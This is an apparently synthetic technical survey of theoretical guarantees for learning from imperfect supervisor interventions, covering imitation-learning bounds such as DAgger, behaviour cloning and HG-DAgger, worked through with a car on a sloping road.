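# Theoretical guarantees for learning from imperfect expert interventions

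## The supervised learner and what a guarantee can bound

Learning from interventions is a way of training an agent, often a robot or a driving program, under a supervisor who stops it or takes over when something looks wrong. The training uses information about who was in control and when. The field draws on imitation learning (training on examples of good behaviour) and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error on a numerical reward). Many of its methods assume that the supervisor performs the task almost perfectly. Real supervisors make mistakes, and the harder question is what one can still prove about an agent trained under them.

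### A car on a sloping road

Suppose a car is on a road that slopes down to the right. At each step the car is in one of three *states*: the centre of its lane, the shoulder, or the ditch. It has two *actions*. Steering keeps a centred car centred and brings a car on the shoulder back to the centre. Coasting lets the car slide one place to the right. Neither action gets the car out of the ditch. The *reward* is 1 for each step that starts in the centre and 0 for any other. A *policy*, written $\pi$, is a rule (possibly random) that gives the action for each state.

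The *value* of a policy is the total reward it can expect, with later rewards counting for less:

$$V^{\pi}(s)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^{t} r_t \,\Big|\, s_0=s\Big]$$

$Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the same total when the first action is $a$ and the policy $\pi$ takes over afterwards. The discount $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* gives an example in which the only reward is a 1 for reaching a goal. A policy that needs $d$ steps to get there has value $\gamma^d$, which is about 0.35 when $\gamma=0.9$ and $d=10$. The weights $1,\gamma,\gamma^2,\dots$ add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10 for this $\gamma$ and acts as a soft horizon. Some papers instead end the task after $H$ steps, and $H$ then appears in their bounds roughly where $1/(1-\gamma)$ would.

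Much of the later analysis uses the *occupancy* $d^{\pi}(s)=(1-\gamma)\sum_t\gamma^t\Pr(s_t=s)$, the share of discounted time that a policy $\pi$ spends in state $s$.

If the supervisor always steers, a car that starts in the centre stays there and collects $1+0.9+0.81+\dots=10$. An untrained learner that always coasts has a value of only 1, because it earns nothing after it leaves the centre. It slides to the shoulder and is in the ditch two steps after the start, so its occupancy is 0.1 in the centre, 0.09 on the shoulder and 0.81 in the ditch.

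### Gate and correction

An intervention involves two separate skills, knowing when to step in and knowing what to do then. Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-OIL*, accordingly model the supervisor as a pair: a *gate* $g$, which gives the probability of intervening, and a *correction* policy $\pi_{\text{sup}}$, which acts while the supervisor is in control. What the car actually does during training follows neither the learner's policy nor the supervisor's. It follows the *executed policy*, a mixture of the two:

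$$\pi_{\text{exe}}(a\mid s)=g(s)\,\pi_{\text{sup}}(a\mid s)+(1-g(s))\,\pi(a\mid s)$$

If the gate fires only on the shoulder, the coasting learner drifts onto it, the supervisor steers the car back, and this repeats forever. The car earns a reward every other step, for a value of $1/(1-0.81)\approx 5.26$.

| Policy | In the centre | On the shoulder | Value from the centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor driving throughout | steer | steer | 10 |
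| Executed policy | coast | steer | 5.26 |
| Learner alone | coast | coast | 1 |

Papers differ on what the gate can depend on. *Guarded Policy Optimization with Imperfect Online Demonstrations* (Xue, Peng and colleagues, 2023) uses a yes-or-no function of the state. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) uses a probability for each state and action, in a setting where the supervisor has only an emergency stop. Teegavarapu's gate can depend on the last several states and actions, which is more realistic but makes guarantees much harder to prove.

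Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLIF*, add a third ingredient, a *reference value* $Q_{\text{ref}}$ by which the supervisor judges actions. It belongs to a policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ that may be much better than anything the supervisor can perform, on the sensible ground that spotting a mistake is often easier than fixing it well. In their model the gate ought to fire when

$$Q_{\text{ref}}(s,\pi_{\text{sup}}(s))>Q_{\text{ref}}(s,\pi(s))+\delta$$

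where the tolerance $\delta$ is the loss that the supervisor will let pass. On the sloping road, take $Q_{\text{ref}}$ to be the value of always steering. Coasting in the centre then costs $10-9.1=0.9$, and coasting on the shoulder costs $9-0=9$. A tolerance of 1 gives exactly the gate in the table.

It also matters whether the learner can see the reward. It can in Xue's setting but not in Luo's, where the interventions have to stand in for the reward, so the two papers' theorems address different problems.

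### How a supervisor goes wrong

*Poor corrections* are a fault in $\pi_{\text{sup}}$ alone. Luo and colleagues give the example of a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. The takeover prevents the crash, but a car trained to copy it learns to brake at the last moment rather than to avoid the situation.

*Missed dangers* and *false alarms* are faults in the gate. Luo's model covers both with a single number, the reliability $q$. The gate fires with probability $q$ when it should and with probability $1-q$ when it shouldn't, so at $q=0.95$ a flawless car would still be interrupted about once in twenty steps. Using one number for both is a simplification, since a nervous supervisor raises more false alarms and a sleepy one misses more dangers. Teegavarapu and colleagues use two separate probabilities in their gate, which responds to stalled progress because they saw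 people do the same.

*Late reactions* are harder to model. Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, use a threshold on accumulated error. The supervisor adds up the costs of all actions in a window of recent steps and takes over when the sum passes a limit, which is higher for a distracted supervisor than for an attentive one. Let the cost of each action on the sloping road be the value it loses. Coasting from the centre to the ditch then adds up to $0.9+9=9.9$, so a supervisor with a limit of 10 never takes over. But accumulation can also catch errors that a step-by-step gate misses. With $\delta=1$, the gate in the table never fires on coasting in the centre, however often it happens, whereas doing so twice in one window adds up to 1.8 and would pass a limit of 1.

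A gate of this kind has memory, but many proofs require a memoryless one. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* states explicitly that its theory uses a gate that depends only on the current state and action, and that reaction delay appears only in the experiments.

*Changing standards* mean that the supervisor's threshold for intervening shifts during training. Zhu and colleagues expect supervisors to relax as the learner improves and to trust it to recover from small errors, so their experiments raise the threshold as interventions accumulate. A swerve that prompted a takeover early in training may not prompt one later, and the learner cannot directly tell whether its driving improved or its supervisor became more lenient.

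### What a theorem can bound

People usually want to know the *suboptimality gap* of the final policy, $V^{*}-V^{\pi}$, where $V^*$ is the value of the best possible policy. For the coasting learner, the gap is $10-1=9$. *Sample complexity* is the amount of data needed to bring the gap below a chosen size. In *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning*, Kakade (2003) describes the question as how much data an agent must collect to learn successfully. When a supervisor is involved, "data" can mean steps driven, labels given or takeovers made, and a method may need little of one kind but a lot of another.

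*Regret* adds up the shortfall during learning instead of judging only the end product. Over $K$ drives with policies $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_K$, the regret against a comparison policy $\pi_c$ is

$$\text{Regret}(K)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(V^{\pi_c}-V^{\pi_k}\big)$$

This formula leaves two choices open. The first is whether to compare against the best policy or the supervisor. In a comparison with the supervisor, regret can be negative if the learner outperforms the supervisor. The second is whether the policies $\pi_k$ are the learner's own or the executed ones. If the coasting learner never improves, its regret against the supervisor over a hundred drives is about 474 for the executed policy and 900 for the learner's own.

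A theorem can also bound the number of interventions, and therefore human effort. A low count is ambiguous evidence of the learner's skill, because an inattentive supervisor also intervenes rarely. Xue measures intervention as a rate $\rho$, the share of time under supervisor control, weighted by how much the supervisor and learner disagree.

*Unsafe actions executed* need their own count, because they may lower the value only modestly. If the gate in the table has a reliability of 0.95, each visit to the shoulder carries a one-in-twenty chance of the ditch, so the zigzagging car is certain to end up there eventually, after twenty visits on average. Yet its value drops only from 5.26 to about 4.46, because discounting reduces the weight of a late disaster. Xue and colleagues therefore define a separate training cost, the discounted sum of penalties for safety violations.

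Whatever the quantity, the thing to check is whose policy the theorem is about. Xue and colleagues prove that if the gate tolerates losses of at most $\delta$, measured on the supervisor's own value, then

$$V^{\pi_{\text{exe}}}\ \ge\ V^{\pi_{\text{sup}}}-\frac{\delta}{1-\gamma}$$

The guarantee applies only to the car with the supervisor in it. Without the supervisor, the value falls from 5.26 to 1, which does not contradict the theorem. The guarantee can also be weak. With $\delta=1$, the lower bound on the sloping road is $10-10=0$, which every policy meets. Setting $\delta=0.9$ raises the bound to 1 without changing this gate's behaviour.

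To extend the guarantee to the learner acting alone, Xue and colleagues add a term equal to $\rho R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)^2$ times the average disagreement between the two policies, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward for one step. Here $\rho$ is 0.47 and the disagreement is at its maximum of 2, so the extra term is about 95. The largest possible gap is only 10, so the bound is correct but uninformative. It becomes informative only when interventions are rare or the learner acts much like its supervisor.

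### The performance difference lemma

Most comparisons between a learner and its supervisor rest on one identity, which Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, used to analyse how a policy improves in small steps. Define the *advantage* $A^{\pi'}(s,a)=Q^{\pi'}(s,a)-V^{\pi'}(s)$: how much better or worse it is to take action $a$ once and then follow $\pi'$ than to follow $\pi'$ from the start. For any two policies,

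$$V^{\pi}-V^{\pi'}=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi},\,a\sim\pi}\big[A^{\pi'}(s,a)\big]$$

In words, this is the average score of $\pi$'s actions in the states that $\pi$ visits, scored by the standard of $\pi'$, multiplied by the effective horizon.

Sun (2021), in *Note on Performance Difference Lemma*, proves the lemma by adding and subtracting the value of a hybrid policy that takes its first action from $\pi$ and all later ones from $\pi'$. The difference in value between the hybrid and $\pi'$ is the expected advantage of that first action. The difference between $\pi$ and the hybrid is $\gamma$ times the original difference, now measured from the next state. Repeating this step gives a sum of expected advantages with weights $1,\gamma,\gamma^2,\dots$, which equals the expected advantage under the occupancy, divided by $1-\gamma$. With a fixed horizon, the same argument gives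 an unweighted sum over $H$ steps, a form that *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) traces to Howard in 1960 as well as to Kakade and Langford.

Now the coasting learner, graded by the always-steering supervisor. The advantage of coasting is $-0.9$ in the centre, $-9$ on the shoulder and 0 in the ditch, where no action changes anything. Weight these by the learner's occupancy:

$$\frac{0.1\times(-0.9)+0.09\times(-9)+0.81\times 0}{0.1}=-0.9-8.1=-9$$

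That matches $1-10$. Nine tenths of the loss comes from a single decision on the shoulder, where the car spends 9% of its discounted time. It spends 81% in the ditch, which adds nothing to the loss because there are no decisions left to make there.

The same sum for the executed policy includes only one mistake, coasting in the centre. The car spends 0.526 of its time there, which gives $0.526\times(-0.9)/0.1\approx-4.74$ and $10-4.74=5.26$, as before. Xue's floor follows from the same kind of sum. When the gate fires, the action is the supervisor's and has an average advantage of zero, and when it doesn't fire, the loss is at most $\delta$. The average advantage is therefore at least $-\delta$, and dividing by $1-\gamma$ completes the proof.

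Weighting the executed policy's mistakes by the supervisor's occupancy would overstate the loss, giving 9 instead of 4.74, because the supervisor's own driving never leaves the centre. The same weighting can also understate the loss. A learner that steers in the centre and coasts on the shoulder loses nothing on this road, because it never reaches the shoulder. With an occasional gust of wind, it ends up in the ditch, but a recording of the supervisor on the windless road would not reveal this problem. Kakade and Langford call this a measure mismatch. An intervention gives the learner some information about the states its own driving leads to.

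There are four views of what information an intervention carries. It can be a *label*, an example of the right action to copy, as in DAgger, an algorithm that collects the supervisor's actions in states the learner has reached. It can be a *warning*, as in Luo's method, where the learner trains to avoid whatever set off the takeover and the correction itself may be worthless. It can be a *guard*, as in Xue's method, which limits the damage while the learner explores for reward on its own. Or it can be an *answer to a request for help*, where the learner decides when to call the supervisor, for instance when its estimates are too uncertain to act on.

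## Interventions as labels: guarantees for imitating the supervisor

The simplest way to use a correction is to copy it. If the supervisor takes over on the shoulder and steers, the learner adds the pair (shoulder, steer) to its training data and fits a policy to all such pairs. A label gives the right action, while a takeover alone only suggests that something was wrong. This approach needs no hand-written reward function and uses ordinary supervised learning, which engineers know how to do well. Corrections also cover the states where the learner's own driving got it into trouble, which are rare in recordings of good driving. If the supervisor's answers are right and mistakes are easy to repair, the learner's shortfall grows only in proportion to the length of the task.

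### Why recordings alone can fail

*Behaviour cloning* fits a policy to recordings of the supervisor, without interaction. Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that if the learner disagrees with the supervisor on a share $\varepsilon$ of steps, averaged over the states the supervisor visits, the resulting loss can grow with the square of the horizon $H$.

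To see why, let the learner and a deterministic supervisor start in the same state and meet the same luck. Until they first disagree, their drives are identical. Adding up the disagreement rates over $H$ steps, the chance of any disagreement during a drive is at most $H\varepsilon$. After that the learner may be somewhere the recordings never went, and it can lose everything that remains, which is at most $H$ if each step pays at most 1. So

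$$V^{\pi_{\text{sup}}}-V^{\pi}\ \le\ H\cdot H\varepsilon = H^2\varepsilon$$

With $H=50$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the chance of a mistake is at most one half and a mistake loses at most 50 in reward, so the bound on the expected loss is 25. On the sloping road, suppose a cloned learner coasts 1% of the time in the centre and always coasts on the shoulder, which is absent from its training data. Its expected reward over 50 steps is 39.5, compared with 50 for the supervisor. The loss of 10.5 is within a factor of three of the bound.

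### DAgger puts the labels where the learner goes

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) introduced DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. The learner acts, and the supervisor labels each state the learner visits with the action the supervisor would have taken. The learner then retrains on all the labeled states collected so far, and the process repeats.

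Their guarantee needs a number for how forgiving the task is. The *recoverability* $u$ is the most that one wrong action can cost if the supervisor's policy acts from then on (several later papers write $\mu$). Now let $\varepsilon$ be the disagreement rate in the states that the learner itself visits. By the performance difference lemma, the gap is a sum over $H$ steps of what the learner's actions lose, by the supervisor's standard, in those same states. Agreement loses nothing and disagreement loses at most $u$, so

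$$V^{\pi_{\text{sup}}}-V^{\pi}\ \le\ uH\varepsilon$$

For $u=2$ and the same $H$ and $\varepsilon$ as before, this is 1 instead of 25.

The improvement requires both a task where the learner can recover quickly from a mistake and labels for the states that mistakes lead to. Suppose a fence replaces the ditch, and a car that has slid against it needs two steps of steering to get back to the centre. One wrong action now loses at most two steps' reward, so $u=2$. The cloned learner still loses 10.5 on this road, because it never learned to steer on the shoulder and stays against the fence until the drive ends. A learner with labels for the shoulder and a 1% error rate everywhere loses at most 1.

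With the ditch restored, labels alone don't help much either. Coasting onto the shoulder at the first step and into the ditch at the second loses 48 steps of reward, so $u=48$ and the DAgger bound is 24, almost the same as for cloning. *How To Guide Your Learner* (2023) notes that recoverability often fails in risk-sensitive environments, which are the ones where people most want a supervisor.

It remains to show that a learner can reach a small error on its own states, which keep changing as it learns. Here Ross and colleagues borrow from online learning, where a learner commits to a policy each round and only then finds out its loss. Let $\ell_i(\pi)$ be the error of policy $\pi$ in the states that the round-$i$ learner $\pi_i$ visits. A method has *no regret* if, over $N$ rounds,

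$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \ell_i(\pi_i)\ \le\ \min_{\pi}\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \ell_i(\pi)+\gamma_N,\qquad \gamma_N\to 0$$

The left side is the average error of each policy on its own states, and at least one policy does no worse than this average. Let $\varepsilon_N$ be the minimum on the right, which is the error of the best single policy on all the labels. Then some policy in the sequence has a gap of at most $uH(\varepsilon_N+\gamma_N)$. Retraining on all the data is a no-regret method if the loss is strongly convex. The loss must also be at least as large as the disagreement count.

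About $uH$ rounds, up to logarithmic factors, reduce the $\gamma_N$ part to a constant, so the published bound is $uH\varepsilon_N+O(1)$. In the worked example, that constant could be as large as the 1 itself, though further rounds shrink it. These figures are for unlimited drives per round. With a fixed number of drives per round, the proof requires on the order of $u^2H^2$ rounds, which is 10,000 in the example, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

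In practice, far fewer rounds were enough. Ross and colleagues trained a controller for a racing game on a track that floats in space, using one lap of about 1,000 labelled frames per round. The DAgger controller had stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds. Extra recordings of the human driver did not improve the cloned controller, because the laps were all alike. In a platform game, the cloned character got stuck against obstacles because the planner it imitated always jumped early and never had to get unstuck.

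### Whether interaction saves demonstrations

The comparison of 25 with 1 holds $\varepsilon$ fixed. How small $\varepsilon$ gets depends on the amount of data, and Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that cloning needs much less data than the older theory suggested. They analyse cloning with the *logarithmic loss*, the negative logarithm of the probability that the learner gave to the supervisor's action. Most practitioners use this loss anyway. Assume that the supervisor is deterministic and that the learner's policy class $\Pi$, the finite set of policies it chooses from, contains the supervisor's policy. Then with $n$ recorded drives and probability at least $1-p$,

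$$V^{\pi_{\text{sup}}}-V^{\pi}\ \le\ 8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/p)}{n}$$

where $R$ is the largest total reward on one drive. The older analysis had another factor of $H$. When every step can pay 1, $R=H$ and the loss is linear in the horizon, with no interaction at all.

The proof uses whole drives instead of single steps. The probability that learner and supervisor disagree anywhere on a drive is the same whichever of them is driving, because the two drives coincide up to the first disagreement. The switch from the supervisor's states to the learner's, which earlier seemed to add a large error, therefore adds none. Cloning with the logarithmic loss fits the distribution of whole drives, and the probability of disagreement falls as $\log|\Pi|/n$ with no factor of $H$. The learner loses at most $R$ on a drive with a disagreement and nothing on any other drive. This result is consistent with the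 bound $H^2\varepsilon$, because the per-step error $\varepsilon$ is smaller than the older theory could guarantee.

Foster and colleagues also prove that interaction can't improve on this in general. They construct a problem with two states, two actions, two candidate policies and $u=1$, on which every method loses at least a constant times $H/n$, even if it can query the supervisor throughout.

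That seems to clash with Rajaraman, Han and colleagues (2021), in *On the value of Interaction and Function approximation in Imitation Learning*. They study problems with $S$ states in which the policy can be different at every time step. Without recoverability, every method loses at least on the order of $SH^2/n$ in the worst case, interactive or not. Their hard case is a cliff, where the learner ends up stuck in a bad state. With recoverability $u$, DAgger improves this to

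$$\frac{uSH\log n}{n}$$

which is the best possible up to logarithms. Here interaction does help, by a factor of about $H/u$, or 25 in the running example.

The two results differ in what the learner has to learn. If it needs a separate rule for each of 50 time steps, a label at step 7 gives no information about step 8. In that setting, Foster and colleagues also find that DAgger replaces $R$ with $u$. If one rule serves all steps, as in nearly all practical work, their DAgger bound is $uH\log|\Pi|/n$. Ignoring constants, this bound is 100 in the running example, which is worse than the 50 for cloning.

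Interaction could still help a lot, though, because the assumptions are strong. The learner has to be able to represent the supervisor's policy exactly, but a human driver sees things that the car's sensors don't, so some disagreement may remain however many drives the learner records. Foster and colleagues show that, for cloning that counts plain disagreements, this remaining error still gets multiplied by $RH$. In this case 25 against 1 is the right comparison, provided that the error rate on the learner's own states is no worse than on the supervisor's. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) supports this with experiments on agents that see only part of the state. Over horizons from 50 to 450 steps, cloning got much worse as the horizon grew and DAgger less so, and the cause was more likely the learner's inability to represent the expert than a shortage of samples.

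*Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) proves that when the expert lies outside the policy class, no computationally efficient method works on every problem, even if it can query the expert. Changing what the learner has to represent can ease the requirement that the policy class contain the expert. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* shows that when the supervisor's policy is too complicated to fit, an interactive learner can model the supervisor's value function instead, but this requires both interaction and value estimates. *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* (2014) uses a related idea, learning from the supervisor's cost-to-go instead of its action.

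Foster and colleagues give a two-step example that fits interventions fairly well. The supervisor's first action is random and follows a very complicated pattern, but a simple second action repairs any first one. A cloning method has to learn that pattern, whereas DAgger can get the first action wrong and learn the repair from a few drives.

Randomness in the supervisor by itself affects how many demonstrations the learner needs. *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) collects the known lower bounds. Bringing the gap below $\Delta$ takes at least on the order of $H/\Delta$ demonstrations from a deterministic supervisor, but $1/\Delta^2$ from a random one, which is 10,000 at $\Delta=0.01$. Foster and colleagues show that interaction does not in general remove the $1/\Delta^2$ rate.

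### Paying by the label

All these results count drives. DAgger asks for a label at every step of a drive, 50 in the example, and neighbouring states often teach nearly the same thing. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, count labelled states instead. Their algorithm, Stagger, lets the learner drive, picks one state at random from the drive, asks for one label and updates at once. If the supervisor is deterministic, $\Pi$ contains its policy and the task has recoverability $u$, then after $N$ labels, with probability at least $1-p$,

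$$V^{\pi_{\text{sup}}}-V^{\pi}\ \le\ uH\,\frac{\log|\Pi|+2\log(1/p)}{N}$$

With 1,000 candidate policies, $p=0.05$ and the usual $H=50$ and $u=2$, a gap of 1 needs about 1,290 labels. The cloning bound requires about 4,240 recorded drives, or 212,000 recorded actions. Loose constants account for part of the difference. In Li and Zhang's comparison, Stagger is better if an interactive label costs much less than $R/u$ times as much as a recorded one, so the break-even point here is a factor of about 25.

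| Setting | Gap to the supervisor, without constants and logarithms of $n$ and $p$ | Data counted |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning, one rule for all steps (Foster and colleagues) | at most $R\log\lvert\Pi\rvert/n$ | recorded drives |
| Any method, separate rules per step, no recovery (Rajaraman and colleagues) | at least $SH^2/n$ in the worst case | drives |
| DAgger, separate rules per step, recoverable (Rajaraman and colleagues) | at most $uSH/n$ | fully labelled drives |
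| Stagger, one rule for all steps, recoverable (Li and Zhang) | at most $uH\log\lvert\Pi\rvert/N$ | labelled states |

On four simulated walking and running tasks of 1,000 steps each, Stagger often needed far fewer labels than cloning. On several tasks it matched or beat cloning with half as many labels, but the gains were small on the easier tasks.

Stagger's drawback for supervised driving is that it gets only one label from each drive, so 1,290 labels require 1,290 drives by a learner that starts out incompetent. Li and Zhang assume that this driving adds no burden. They also leave the effort required by real interventions for later work, noting that a short burst of corrective driving may take less effort than labelling each of its states separately.

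Starting from recordings helps while the learner is still incompetent. Li and Zhang's second algorithm, Warm-Stagger, first discards every policy that contradicts the recordings and then proceeds as before. They construct a task in which the supervisor normally drives along a cliff edge and occasionally moves to a safe slope. A wrong action on the slope leads to a rest area, where an untrained learner gets stuck. Recordings teach the learner to drive along the edge, but they never show the rest area because the supervisor never goes there. Stagger alone keeps falling off the edge before it can learn much else. Warm-Stagger can match the supervisor with a modest set of recordings and a constant number of labels.

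### When the supervisor chooses which states to label

DAgger requires people to keep indicating how they would steer while something else is steering. In *HG-DAgger*, Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) argue that this degrades the labels, because people rely on feeling the car respond. If control switches at random, the steering seems to lag, and they start to overcorrect.

In HG-DAgger ("human-gated" DAgger), the supervisor watches the car drive, takes over when it leaves the set of states they consider safe, drives it back and returns control. Only the supervisor's actions during these interventions become labels, which are added to an initial set of ordinary demonstrations. Kelly and colleagues tested this on a two-lane road with parked cars to steer around. Each method started from 10,000 demonstrated actions and added about 2,000 labels in each of five rounds. In simulation, HG-DAgger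 learned faster and more steadily than DAgger, which became unstable in the later rounds, when the human had less control. Kelly and colleagues suspect that the perceived lag caused this instability.

HG-DAgger is a kind of DAgger, but it does not inherit the bound $uH\varepsilon$, and the sloping road gives a counterexample. If the supervisor intervenes only on the shoulder and the learner starts without demonstrations, every label it receives is "shoulder, steer". The learner learns these labels perfectly, so its error on labelled states is zero and the formula gives a gap of zero. Without the supervisor, however, it zigzags between centre and shoulder, as the executed policy did earlier, and collects 25 out of 50.

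The $\varepsilon$ in the theorem is an average over all the states the learner visits, and on this road half of those have no label. Demonstrations of centred driving would supply the missing labels in this example, but they would not label states that the supervisor never drives through and never finds alarming enough to interrupt, such as a slow drift along the edge of the lane.

Takeovers also change which states the car reaches. Ross and colleagues bound this effect for a supervisor who controls each step with a fixed probability $\beta$. The distribution of states then differs from the learner's own by at most $2H\beta$, where the largest possible difference is 2. For $H=50$, the bound is uninformative unless $\beta$ is below 2%. Real takeovers are more selective than this random control, because they keep the car out of the states that would have followed the learner's mistake. The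 change in the state distribution shrinks as the learner improves and interventions become rare, but states where the supervisor does not intervene still lack labels.

The performance difference lemma shows what would restore a guarantee. Let $\varepsilon_{\text{lab}}$ be the disagreement rate on labelled states. Suppose that wherever the gate fires, the learner acting alone spends at most $\kappa$ times as large a share of its time in a state as that state has among the labels. Suppose also that wherever the gate stays silent, the final learner's action loses at most $\delta$ by the supervisor's own value. Splitting the sum into these two kinds of state gives

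$$V^{\pi_{\text{sup}}}-V^{\pi}\ \le\ H\,(\kappa\,u\,\varepsilon_{\text{lab}}+\delta)$$

With $\kappa=5$, $\delta=0.02$ and the usual values for the other parameters, the bound is 6, compared with 1 for full DAgger labels. In the counterexample, $\delta=1$, so the bound is 50, and the actual loss is 25, which is within the bound.

The condition on $\delta$ has to hold for the *final* learner, but the supervisor's silence was a response to earlier versions. Retraining can change what the learner does in a quiet state because there is no label there to constrain it. A remedy that takes little extra labeling is to label some randomly chosen states as well. If a fifth of all labels come from random points on the final learner's own drives, then $\kappa$ is at most 5 in every state and the $\delta$ term is no longer needed. The learner keeps changing during training, so this holds only approximately.

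*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, says that adding corrections to the data helps only when they are accurate and cover the relevant failures. Coverage is hard to check with a human gate, which *How To Guide Your Learner* calls unreliable because people's behaviour varies so much.

### Random errors average out and systematic ones don't

Suppose now that the supervisor's labels are not always right, and that it mislabels the shoulder 30% of the time, independently each time. The majority of 100 labels is then wrong with probability below 0.0004, so more data solves the problem if the learner acts on the most common label. But a learner that reproduces the labels in proportion to their frequency will coast on the shoulder 30% of the time, however much data it has.

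Noise does far more damage in recordings than in answers to queries, because a wrong action in a recording also changes where the car goes next. If a supervisor makes errors on 10% of steps, only about one 50-step drive in 194 is free of them. *Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression* (Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues, 2023) proves that learning from a noisy expert's recordings alone can take a number of samples exponential in the horizon, and that interactive queries avoid this.

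Their algorithm also saves on labels. It asks only when some model that still fits the past answers could overturn its current choice. What it has to pay depends on the supervisor's *margin*, the difference in probability between the most likely label and the runner-up, which is 0.4 on the shoulder in the example above. For the basic version of the problem, in which actions do not affect later states, let $T_\theta$ be the number of rounds with a margin of at most $\theta$. Up to logarithms, the regret and the number of queries are at most

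$$\min_\theta\Big\{\theta T_\theta+\frac{\text{Reg}}{\theta}\Big\}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \min_\theta\Big\{T_\theta+\frac{\text{Reg}\cdot E}{\theta^2}\Big\}$$

Here $\text{Reg}$ is the regret of the underlying prediction method (about $\log|\mathcal F|$ for a finite set $\mathcal F$ of models), and $E$ is the eluder dimension, which measures how long such models can keep disagreeing on new inputs. If the margin is always above 0.4, both quantities depend on the number of rounds only through logarithms. The imitation version has the same terms, but it counts low-margin states only if the noise-free supervisor would visit them, so the supervisor's uncertainty about other states doesn't weaken the guarantee.

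Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, make the line between harmless and harmful errors more precise. In their model the supervisor gives the clean action with probability $1-\eta$ and otherwise draws from a noise distribution. Once $\eta$ exceeds roughly $1/H$, which is 2% for 50 steps, recordings run into the exponential cost. With queries and known noise, the number of rounds needed for a gap of $\Delta$ is on the order of $H^2\log|\Pi|/(\Delta^2(1-\eta)^2)$. If the noise is unknown but the clean supervisor is deterministic, and the noise puts at most a share $m$ on any one action, the number is

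$$\frac{\log|\Pi|}{\Delta\,\big(1-\eta(1+m)\big)^2}$$

The bracket is the smallest possible difference in probability between the right action and the most likely wrong one, since the right action has a probability of at least $1-\eta$ and any wrong one at most $\eta m$. Labels stay informative until 91% of them are noise if the noise spreads evenly over ten wrong actions, but only until 50% if it always lands on the same one. As $\eta$ approaches the limit, the amount of data required grows without bound. Beyond the limit, the most common label can be wrong, in which case more data makes the learner more confident in the wrong action.

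A *systematic* error is one that the supervisor makes every time, or nearly every time, in the same state. The overall error rate may be tiny, but within that state $\eta$ is close to 1. The learner copies such errors, as with the safety driver's last-moment braking. Takeovers that always come late cause a related problem, because the labels begin only once the car is in trouble. The overcorrection that Kelly and colleagues worried about would also be systematic if the steering seemed to lag in the same way each time. Their gate therefore reduces coverage to make the labels more accurate, and whether coverage or accuracy matters more depends on the task.

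### The supervisor's own gap

Every upper bound in this section compares the learner with the supervisor. The distance to the best possible policy has a second part:

$$V^{*}-V^{\pi}=\big(V^{*}-V^{\pi_{\text{sup}}}\big)+\big(V^{\pi_{\text{sup}}}-V^{\pi}\big)$$

If the supervisor earns 45 out of a possible 50 and the imitation error is at most 1, the learner's total gap is at most 6. Even perfect imitation leaves a gap of 5. Li and Zhang list this among the limitations of their method.

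Random errors are a partial exception, because we can compare the learner with a noise-free version of the supervisor. On the original road with the ditch and $\gamma=0.9$, a supervisor who wants to steer but coasts by accident 10% of the time has a value of about 8.54. A learner that copies the most common label in each state always steers and has a value of 10. Systematic errors stay in the first bracket, and collecting more labels does not reduce them.

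A small $u$ also doesn't mean that the supervisor is good, because $u$ measures losses by the supervisor's own standard. A supervisor who always coasts has $u=0$, because no action is worse than coasting. This supervisor earns 1 out of 50, and the DAgger bound guarantees only that the learner does at least that well.

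## Interventions as warnings: guarantees for learning from their timing

Someone who can't drive can still see that a car is heading for a ditch. A learner that trains on when this person takes over can aim for the best driving the person can recognise, even if the person steers badly. Periods without a takeover are also evidence, because a supervisor who doesn't intervene probably thinks the car is doing well enough. But the learner has to find the right action some other way, usually by trial and error.

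### Silence as approval

*Learning from Interventions* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2020) presents *Expert Intervention Learning* (EIL), in which the learner fits a value function using both takeovers and periods without them as constraints. EIL assumes that the supervisor considers some set $G$ of state-action pairs good enough. The supervisor leaves the car alone while it stays in $G$, even if they would have driven differently, and takes over as soon as it leaves $G$ to drive it back.

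The learner has a cost function $c_\theta(s,a)$ with adjustable parameters $\theta$ and always takes the action with the lowest cost. Every drive adds constraints on these costs, relative to a fixed threshold $B$:

| Part of the drive | Constraint |
|---|---|
| Learner in control, no takeover soon afterwards | $c_\theta(s,a)\le B$ |
| Learner in control, last steps before a takeover | $c_\theta(s,a)>B$ |
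| Supervisor in control | $c_\theta(s,a)<c_\theta(s,a')$ for every other action $a'$ |

The constraints on the learner's own actions require only a record of when the supervisor intervened. The constraint on the supervisor's actions is ordinary imitation, weighted by $\lambda$.

Learning from the timing of interventions requires choosing how many steps before a takeover count as bad. Suppose the supervisor on the sloping road intervenes only on the shoulder and the learner always coasts. If only the last step counts, coasting is bad on the shoulder but good enough in the centre, so the learner can keep zigzagging between the two. If the last two steps count, coasting is bad in both places, which gives the learner a reason to steer in both. In tests with a model car, Spencer and colleagues marked the last 15 steps as bad because the car's controller planned 15 steps ahead.

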